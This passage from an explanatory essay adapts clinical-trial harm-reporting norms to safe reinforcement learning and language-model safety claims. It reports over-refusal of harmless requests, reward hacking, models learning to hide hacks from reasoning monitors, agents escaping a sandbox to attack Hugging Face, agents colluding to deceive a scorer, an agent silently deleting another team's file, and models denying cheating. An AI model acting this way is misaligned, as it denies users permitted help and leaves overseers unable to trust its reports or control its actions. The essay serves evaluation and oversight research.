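An audit could supply that figure. The auditors would run a systematic search like that of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, updated and limited to papers that test a new method and claim gains in both safety and reward. They would then draw a random sample, because well-known papers may be better reported than others. With 150 papers, an estimate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus eight percentage points.

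Two people would read each paper independently and fill in the same coding sheet. A first version could look like this:

| Choice | What coders record from the paper | What they look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reason for the selection; results with the constraint switched off | Tasks that the authors ran but left out |
| Threshold | Value and reason; how close each method came | Runs with other thresholds |
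| Checkpoint | Selection rule; whether separate episodes tested the chosen policy | Results of the other checkpoints |
| Training length | Number of steps and reason | Runs that stopped early or continued for longer |
| Rival methods | Source of the settings; number of tuning runs for each method | Better results for a rival |
| Safety measure | Definition; whether it covers all of training | Total unsafe steps, and cost under standard measures |
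| Chance | Number of seeds; type of interval; excluded data | Failed seeds and deleted values |
| Placement | Whether each harm result is in the abstract, main text or appendix | Harm results that appear nowhere in the paper |

The coders would compare their answers before settling disagreements. Simple percentage agreement can look too good when most papers get the same answer, so researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*:

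**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

If both coders answer "yes" for 80% of papers, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69. A low kappa for an item would mean its wording needs work before the main count.

The second stage would follow the studies that compared journal articles with unpublished clinical study reports of the same trials. A training log can take the place of the clinical study report, since it may contain every episode's reward and cost. For each paper with usable logs, the auditors would calculate how much of the recorded harm the article discloses. They would also test the headline claim by changing one choice at a time, for example using the last checkpoint for every method, moving the pass mark slightly or leaving out each task in turn. The share of claims that hold under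 all of these changes would be more informative than a count of missing items, because some omissions don't affect the conclusion.

Authors who release complete logs probably report more carefully than those who don't. The auditors should therefore ask the other authors for their logs, publish the response rate and rerun a random selection of the experiments for which only code is available. They should also finalize the coding sheet and the list of changes before they see any results, because otherwise the results could influence their choices, as in the papers they audit.

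### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

An auditor can often rerun a simulated experiment, and so may be able to recover a result that a paper left out. A medical trial that failed to ask patients about dizziness can't be repeated so quickly. Tomilin and colleagues needed two weeks on one graphics processor for their full set of experiments, and estimate that the older Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. They have released their code, as have Ramanujam and colleagues. Missing results are therefore less damaging than in medicine, provided somebody reruns the experiments.

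Repeating an experiment can take a lot of resources, and the repeat isn't always exact. *SafeBranch* used one seed because each training run required so much simulation, and experiments on physical robots still take time and damage parts. Public code may not reproduce the original runs if its settings have changed. Two versions of the same task can also behave differently. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a walking task in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, its return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the cost limit by less in CRAX. A rerun that fails to match a paper is therefore weak evidence of selective reporting.

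Short runs also make it easier to select a favorable result. A researcher whose simulator finishes a run in 13 minutes could do 100 runs in a day and publish the most flattering one, which a drug company can't do with large trials. The researcher might regard the other 99 runs as ordinary development.

The biggest gap is the lack of an earlier plan to compare with the paper. Study 329 had a protocol, so Le Noury and colleagues could show that its favourable outcomes were not in the original version. Safe-learning researchers usually register nothing before they train, so an auditor who finds an unpublished threshold or task in the logs can't tell whether it was a preliminary test or was left out because the results were disappointing. The dated history of a code repository may show when researchers changed a default or added a task, but it won't show runs they never saved.

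## Safety and capability claims for language models and agents

Like the inventors of safe robots, developers of language models claim that a new model is more useful and does less harm. A language model generates text, and an *agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs. No simulator can detect a harmful answer the way it detects a robot in a hazard, so somebody has to judge the answer. Training needs millions of judgements, so developers usually get them from another neural network that has learned from human judgements. In that case, both the reward and the cost are estimates.

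### Helpfulness as reward and harm as cost

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single comparison covers both helpfulness and harm, each annotator has to decide how to weigh one against the other. One annotator may prefer a clear recipe for a poison and another a polite refusal, and the reward model learns some average of their preferences.

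Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the questions. Annotators compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also marked each answer as harmful or harmless. The first comparison trained a reward model R, and the other judgements trained a cost model C that gives harmful answers a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero. For a prompt x and an answer y, the language model then solves the constrained problem from robotics:

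**maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d**

with d at or below zero. As in the robot tasks, a Lagrange multiplier sets the price of harm, but because harmless answers have negative costs, it can fall as well as rise even when d is zero.

After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, the share of its answers that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Evaluators also compared answers from the original and final models, and Dai and colleagues converted these comparisons into Elo ratings. The final model's rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. A gap of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so evaluators would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

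The new model improved on Alpaca on both measures, but Alpaca was easy to beat, since more than half of its answers on this test were harmful. Neither the ratings nor the harm rate shows how often the new model refuses harmless requests. The constraint also limits only the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 20 average −1.6, which satisfies a threshold of zero even though one answer is very harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes penalising any cost above the threshold on each prompt, so that very cautious answers to other prompts can't offset it.

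In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model against a pessimistic estimate of its cost. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and release it only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the threshold. Few robot papers do as much. But the bound accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. If the cost model scores a kind of harmful answer as harmless, testing on more prompts will tighten the bound without correcting that mistake.

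OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) dropped the threshold. Its training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer that gets zero on either receives no reward. The paper reports safer answers to ambiguous requests, less severe failures and more helpfulness. But multiplying the scores still sets a trade-off between them, since an answer scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets the same reward as one scoring 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety.

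### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every prompt. Many models do a milder version of this, called *over-refusal*, in which they refuse some harmless prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure it, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. In *OR-Bench*, a much larger test by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Much of the apparent difference in safety among that generation of models therefore came from how readily they refused prompts in general.

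The tradeoff between answering fewer harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones can look very different when the prompts include realistic proportions of each. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful. An old model answers 10% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, while a new model answers 5% and refuses 3%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 50 |
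| Harmless requests refused | 990 | 2,970 |

An abstract could truthfully report that a new model halves harmful answers even if the model also refuses about 40 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That tradeoff may be good for questions about nerve agents but poor for questions about medication. Papers should therefore report the harm rate together with the refusal rate on harmless requests, measured on the same version of the model with the same settings, and preferably estimate how common each kind of request is in use.

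### When a more capable model scores as safer

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) described a different problem in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, and found that across many models this score correlated highly with scores on many safety benchmarks. On these benchmarks, a developer can publish a better safety score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

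Whether a safety score follows capability can depend on the metric. Calibration is an example. A model is well calibrated if it's right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

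Safety gains that come from greater capability can still be real. A model that gives fewer wrong drug doses because it knows more medicine will hurt fewer people. The correlation between capability and safety scores matters when a paper credits a safety method for the gain. Suppose models with a capability score of 80 usually score 80 on a safety test, and a new model with that capability scores 82, up from its predecessor's 70. The gain is 12 points, but only two of them are more than its capability would predict. A developer can report both figures by also comparing the new model with others of equal capability, or with a copy trained the same way but without the safety method.

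### The same judge in training and testing

Like a robot with a learned cost, a language model that trains against a learned judge will exploit some of the judge's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitations. With k for the distance between the trained model and the original (the square root of a standard statistical measure), the true score under reinforcement learning followed

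**true score = k(α − β ln k)**

where α and β are constants for each reward model. The true score rises, peaks when ln k = α/β − 1, and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps climbing. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a distance of about 20, and by 55 the whole gain has gone. Anyone who tested the result with the same imitation would have reported steady progress.

Using a cost model for both training and evaluation carries the same risk when measuring harm. Dai and colleagues used human evaluators, which is a strength of their paper. A developer who relies on an automatic judge should report the score from a judge that played no part in training, and how often that judge disagrees with people on a random sample.

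Even a separate judge can change a ranking if it misses a larger share of one model's cheating than another's. Suppose model A cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, while model B cheats in 12% but hides it better, so the monitor catches only 60%. The published rates would be 9.0% for A and 7.2% for B, making B look safer even though it cheats more often.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model read every run and flagged cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how many known cheats it missed, and called the results lower bounds.

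According to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%, so it could easily have ranked worst of the three OpenAI models by chance. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models would not admit to cheating, so asking them was no substitute for a monitor.

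Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed every successful cheat by hand, but they describe the results as detections by their current tool and make no absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Checking flagged cases by hand removes false alarms but does not find cheats that were never flagged. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect their use without a person or a language model as judge. This should be much more reliable for the planted loopholes, although an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

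### Disputes over the cost to capability

Early experiments disagreed about whether training for safety makes a model worse at other things, a loss still called the *alignment tax*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that scores on several public tests of reading and translation fell after RLHF, and that mixing in some of the original training recovered much of the loss. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that small models lost ability while larger ones gained it on most tests.

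Researchers also disagree about whether safety training weakens models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on examples of safe behaviour. The models gave fewer harmful answers but scored lower on reasoning tests, and short, direct refusals reduced their scores more than examples in which the model reasoned first. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It reports safety comparable to full retraining, with models reasoning about as well as before. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) taught models to reason about the text of the safety rules, and reports better resistance to manipulation and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

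These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the loss of capability depends on the training method, and crude methods cause more of it. *Safety Tax* is good evidence that a loss can happen, but not that it must. The findings of no loss are limited by the size of the test. On 500 questions with 90% correct answers before and after, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 3.7 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent (less if both models answer the same questions and the analysis pairs them). A loss of three points could therefore go undetected. A claim of no loss needs a maximum acceptable loss set beforehand, as in a non-inferiority trial. A mathematics test also can't detect the loss that users are most likely to notice, which is a model refusing to help with their work.

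### Gemini 4 Argon and the vanishing mentions

*Reward hacking* means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent asked to write a working program might write one that prints the expected test results. Models often describe such plans in their written reasoning, which makes the hacks easier to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned a hack, and it learned to keep hacking without mentioning it.

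At Google the same thing happened by accident. On 13 October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had also reached the model's reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training,

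- the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%,
- features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure describes a 61% fall in words, and a model can use fewer words per hack, so the number of openly discussed hacks need not have fallen by 61%. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and 888 were mentioned, a 61% fall would leave 346 mentioned hacks. If those were 63.6% of the total, there would be only about 540 hacks at the end. Hacking would then have fallen by almost half, but based on the solutions, it appears to have risen.

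If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, which is an assumption, the run looks like this:

| For every 1,000 hacks at the start | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | four times as many |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

The wording showed the safest-looking of the four trends, and a developer who monitored only that could have published it as a success. The count of mentioned hacks also improved slightly. Only someone who examined the solutions would have known that hacking had become more common and that a monitor reading the reasoning could now miss more than a third of it.

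Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there. This is the right comparison for testing the causal claim, but with only one run on each side, differences between runs could account for part of the gap. The direction does agree with OpenAI's deliberate experiment. The size of the danger is harder to judge from relative changes, because a 26% rise could take hacking from 1% of solutions to 1.26%, or from 40% to about 50%.

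A model's reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer even when nobody has penalised the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) estimated how often models settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, with rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. Those models are now old, and the low rates come from questions on which a model had no penalty to avoid. A related worry is that a model that can control its reasoning on request could presumably leave things out. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

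### What developers disclose in system cards

In a *system card*, a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is this field's closest equivalent to a trial report, and developers write it about their own products. Reporting standards were low but have risen. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its report in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, and that one governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". The Argon report appeared in the same month as the model it covers and has more than 90 pages, including a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach.

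Google deserves credit for including the accident, since the result is unflattering and comes from a run that no customer will ever use. The equivalent in robotics would be a failed tuning run, and robot papers almost never include those. Dragan and Popa also disclose that Argon itself tried to game its grading during training in rare cases. "Rare" is hard to compare across developers because it could mean one attempt in a thousand tasks or one in a million, and with enough tasks either rate could mean thousands of attempts.

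The safety and capability claims are also split between documents. Kavukcuoglu's announcement of the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), went online two hours before the safety post, under the subtitle "Built to solve your hardest problems". Readers have to piece together whether the version that solved the hardest problems also passed the safety tests, with the same settings and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers biological and cyber threats, self-improvement, resistance to manipulation and the model's use inside the company. Mowshowitz skips much of it because so many entries "look exactly the way you would expect". A longer card is less likely to omit results, but it also makes an awkward result easier to overlook.

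Rates describe some of the worst events poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This could be counted as one event or as 1,200, and either count might be a tiny share of all test runs.

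*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent evaluator METR, describes incidents one by one, which conveys their severity better than a percentage does. It includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of the 25, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because METR did not include every cheating attempt it found and there is no count of the runs in which nothing happened.

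### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes it possible to report failures as a share of the tests run. The security startup launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Its own researchers write the benchmarks, run them on each new model, and keep them private so that the questions don't end up in training data. The reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

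The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each variant of a scenario runs five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

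The same outside evaluator tested all 20 models on the same tasks, which no collection of system cards can offer. The differences between the top and bottom models are far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the result for Gemini 4 Neon, just above it, is also uncertain.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where an agent cheats. An agent scores 4% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the scenario where the first agent always cheats should avoid that agent. Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments behind the scenarios, so a buyer can at least check whether the cheating is concentrated in one environment.

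The cheating rate is reported without a measure of task performance. An agent that gives up at once never cheats, so a buyer would also want to know how often each agent finished the job honestly. The rate also doesn't distinguish better values from greater skill. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5, possibly because Anthropic trained it against cheating, or because a stronger model needs to cheat less. A comparison at equal capability, like Ren and colleagues', would help separate these explanations.

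A comparison with the British results is even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of AISI's runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% of Gray Swan's, but the tasks, rules and detectors all differ. A lower cheating rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect.

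Reports that repeat such figures easily get the units wrong. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8% of *scenarios*, which would be a fifth of one scenario. The error was larger for the tracker's results on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a 94.3% chance of being compromised at least once in 15 different attacks. Faisal's article changed this to success "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". If every attack were equally likely to work and independent of the others, a 94.3% chance over 15 attacks would mean only about 17% for each. Both rates are alarming, but Faisal's is more than five times as high. The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks,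 so a developer could choose which one to advertise. Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with 2.3%, although several Gemini models do badly on cheating.

Gray Swan is partly independent. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models rank highest. This is not evidence that the scores are biased, but because the test questions are private, outsiders can't check for bias by rerunning the benchmark, as they can with a robot simulator.

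Reporting a rate per run also assumes that agents work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

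Related steps in a robot's episode only make an interval too narrow, but agents in a team influence each other, so testing them separately also gives the wrong average. Vaid's figures imply an overall rate of 23% if half the agents in a network have a cheating neighbour. A developer who tested the agents one at a time might have reported about 2%.

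## Reporting norms adapted from clinical trials

Even an accurate cheating rate or average episode cost can leave out what a reader needs to judge whether a method is both safer and better at its task. Medical researchers have tried to prevent such omissions by agreeing on what every trial report should contain. Their most detailed list for harms is CONSORT Harms 2022, by Junqueira and colleagues, and much of it applies to learning methods with small changes.

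### How medical researchers made their checklist

The team started from a ten-item checklist published in 2004 and collected 13 reviews that had compared trial reports with it. The 2022 guideline gives the number of trials as 522. This seems to be an error, because *Time to improve the reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials* (Junqueira, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) describes the same exercise in more detail and counts 552 trials published up to 2004 and 1,201 published later.

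The reviews found a fault in the checklist as well as in the trials. One item combined seven requirements, including the absolute risk in each group, the severity of events and suitable figures for recurring events. Some reviewers scored each part separately and others scored the whole item, so an author who supplied only a few parts might appear to have complied. The 2021 paper therefore recommends avoiding items with several parts.

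The team then drew up 26 candidate items and sent them to statisticians, doctors, journal editors, regulators, people from industry and patient representatives. In the first survey round, 211 people rated each item on a five-point scale, and 92 did so in the second. The team had decided beforehand that 68% agreement was enough to keep or drop an item. Two proposals failed. One would have put the assessment of harms in the title of every trial report, and the other would have required authors to describe how they decided whether a treatment had caused an event.

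Several respondents worried that the checklist would become too long, so the team wrote the harms items into the general CONSORT checklist and found that most of the existing items needed only minor changes. In September 2019, 18 of the people involved settled the text at a two-day meeting in Edmonton. They modified 13 items, mostly by adding a phrase such as "benefits and harms", and wrote three new ones. Under the new items, authors should explain how they found harms they hadn't planned to measure, give reasons for leaving out any outcome, and report zero events when no harm occurred.

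The general checklist now includes much of this. In the 2010 version, authors were to report all *important* harms in each group, which let them decide what was important. Hopewell and colleagues dropped that word in the 2025 version.

Expert consensus doesn't prove that each reporting item helps readers make better decisions, and people who answer a survey about harms probably care more about the subject than most researchers. The best argument for an item is that it would have exposed a particular kind of failure, such as an observation period that ended too early. Reporting norms for learning papers need the same justification.

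### Nine norms and their origins

Safe-learning researchers have already proposed some of what the medical checklist requires. In 2019, Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's return, its compliance with the constraint and the safety cost incurred throughout training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty and, for safety-critical tasks, the worst case and the average of the worst outcomes. The other norms in this table are adapted from the medical checklist.

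| Norm for a learning paper | CONSORT Harms 2022 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measures and thresholds fixed before the reported runs | Item 6a | Adaptation (Ray and colleagues standardised the measures, but not when to choose them) |
| A search for unexpected harms | Item 6c (new) | Adaptation |
| The same observation period for reward and harm, including early training | Item 14a | Ray and colleagues, for harm |
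| Exposure and exclusions for each method | Items 13a and 16 | Adaptation |
| Differences with intervals, both absolute and relative | Items 17a and 17b | Uncertainty: *Deep Reinforcement Learning*; absolute and relative together: adaptation |
| Explicit zeros | Item 17c (new) | Adaptation |
| Reasons for omitted results, and where to find them | Items 17a2 (new) and 24 | Adaptation |
| Harm beside reward in the abstract | Item 1b | Adaptation |
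| Numbers in place of the word "safe" | Notes on terminology | Adaptation |

### What to decide before training

Medicine requires authors to **define harms in advance** because trial reports often differ from their own plans. Hopewell and colleagues cite evidence that the outcomes in published articles frequently depart from those in the protocol or registry, often in favour of statistically significant results. They also break an outcome into five parts, which prevents authors from keeping its name while changing what it means. The same five parts work for a learning method:

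| Part of the definition | Example from a trial | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Depression | Contact with hazards |
| Measurement | Total score on a standard scale | 1 for each step in contact with a hazard or vase, otherwise 0 |
| Figure for each participant or episode | Change since the start | Total over the episode |
| Summary for the group or method | Share whose score fell by at least half | Share of episodes with a total above 25 |
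| Time | Eight weeks after random assignment | Final policy after 10 million steps |

An author who specified only the first part could later choose to report the average cost, the share of bad episodes or the best of several checkpoints.

Writing the definitions takes perhaps an afternoon. The larger difficulty is that researchers develop a method by looking at results, so they can't honestly claim to have chosen everything beforehand. They can, however, finish development, save a dated copy of the code, thresholds and definitions, and then train again with new seeds. Only these new runs would count as a test of the claim. In CRAX, ten more runs of plain PPO on the robot-arm task would take a little over two hours. On a physical robot, a second batch may be impractical, and researchers should then describe the comparison as exploratory. As in clinical trials, they may still change a definition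 after starting if they disclose the change and the reason.

One objection is that no single list can fit every kind of constraint, from battery wear to collisions with people to a chatbot's answers. Medical researchers face the same difficulty, since the outcomes that matter for cancer differ from those for back pain. They address it with a *core outcome set*, a minimum list of outcomes that researchers in one area of health agree to measure in every trial, along with any others a particular trial needs.

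Safe learning papers could do the same by reporting a few shared measures and one main harm measure that matches the constraint. For a limit on average cost, the main measure would be the average cost, and for a zero-violation constraint it would be the share of episodes with any unsafe step. A chatbot's core set would include harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The objection still holds for comparisons between papers, because methods designed for different constraints can be compared only on the measures they share.

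A symptom questionnaire detects only the symptoms it lists, so trial researchers also **search for unexpected harms** by listening for problems that patients raise themselves. Junqueira and colleagues want authors to explain how they did this, for example by quoting the question they asked or publishing the blank form.

A simulator's cost signal, like a questionnaire in a clinical trial, records only the harms its designer chose to include. If the designer counted only the robot's own contact with a hazard, the signal won't record that the robot pushed a block through it. A learning paper should therefore state whether anyone watched the trained policies, how many episodes they watched, how they chose them, what they were looking for, and whether they knew which method they were watching. The episodes should be a random sample, because a sample of high-cost episodes would mostly show harms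 that the signal had already recorded.

Watching episodes takes little time for many simulated tasks. With Tomilin and colleagues' step lengths, a 1,000-step episode lasts eight seconds for CRAX's Point robot and 50 seconds for the Spider, so a hundred episodes would take about 13 minutes for Point and 83 minutes for the Spider. Authors should list what the observers noticed without testing it for statistical significance, since Junqueira and colleagues consider such tests of little relevance for harms that nobody looked for systematically.

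Checking how an agent behaved can also change how readers interpret a low cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and with a new method that rewards the car when a camera image matches descriptions of good driving. In the hardest setting, the new method had fewer episodes with very high cost. But in 28.6% of its episodes the car had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. The researchers acknowledge that the lower cost may partly reflect cars that drove less. On a separate racing task, no policy completed the route, and a lower cost largely meant the car had covered less distance.

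### What to count, and for how long

A clinical trial may record harms for only part of the period in which it measures benefits, as the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib did when it stopped counting heart attacks early. CONSORT Harms therefore asks for the dates of both periods. For a learning method, the **observation period** for both reward and harm should start at the first training step, and authors should report the final policy's results separately.

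Results are easier to interpret when they all cover the same period. Belouadah and colleagues' main table takes return and cost from the last 100 of 500 epochs, while their violation frequency covers the last 350. Each choice is reasonable, but a reader can't combine the two to find out how much reward the robot earned during the period in which it broke the constraint, and neither covers early training. Using a common period takes almost no extra work, because the training software already has the numbers, and it stops authors from leaving out a bad start.

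**Exposure and exclusions** matter because researchers may stop a training run that goes badly, much as patients stop taking a drug that harms them. The cost rate can then make a method look safer than it is, even if it includes every step. Suppose a researcher starts ten runs of 10 million steps. Eight finish, with 200,000 unsafe steps each. The other two go badly wrong, and the researcher stops each after a million steps, 300,000 of them unsafe. The cost rate is 0.020 for the finished runs and only 0.027 for all ten. If the two stopped runs had continued to the end at the same rate, the overall figure would have been 0.076.

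Clinical trial reports show how many people entered the trial, how many left and why, and how many were included in the analysis. A learning paper can similarly report, in one or two lines per method, how many runs started, crashed, were restarted or stopped, and were included in the results. It should also give the number of training steps and test episodes, with tuning runs listed separately. Keeping a log from the start saves the researcher the tedious work of reconstructing these numbers later.

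Some papers already report much of this. Yun and colleagues report that they trained each method with ten seeds, chose one checkpoint per seed using ten-episode evaluations, and tested that checkpoint on 1,000 episodes. Readers therefore know that each method's results come from ten policies and 10,000 episodes. *CAPSULE* also reports its exposure, which was five seeds and a million training steps.

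### How to present the results

Hopewell and colleagues describe a common error in trial reports, giving a confidence interval for each group but none for the difference between the groups. Readers who judge the difference by whether the two intervals overlap can be wrong, because the intervals may overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. A learning paper that claims an improvement should give a confidence interval for the improvement, calculated from the variation between seeds.

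A report should also give both the absolute and the relative difference. According to Hopewell and colleagues, doctors and the public tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. On the hardest driving setting, Tetteh and Fleming report that the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 percentage points (interval 3.2 to 21.8), or 39% in relative terms. They also trained a second set of policies with the same settings and found that the two sets differed by 8.2 points, so they treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise.

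These figures take minutes to calculate once the runs exist, but the choice of average needs care. Many researchers now use the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This stops one lucky run from inflating a method's return, but when applied to costs, it drops the most dangerous runs. If eight seeds have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 200, the ordinary mean is 48 and the interquartile mean is 10. Belouadah and colleagues use it for both return and cost. Yun and colleagues do too, but also publish the largest violation in any episode and the safety rate of the worst seed, which shows readers what the average leaves out.

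**Explicit zeros** show that researchers checked for an event and found none. Junqueira and colleagues reproduce a table from a trial of dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug, in which both entries for Fournier's gangrene, a rare and dangerous infection, are zero. Without that row, a doctor couldn't tell whether nobody had the infection or nobody had checked, and a researcher pooling several trials would have to leave this one out. A learning paper should likewise report "0 of 2,000 episodes, ten seeds" and add the upper bound on the event rate that this result supports. The row takes up little space, and it also shows how small the test was.

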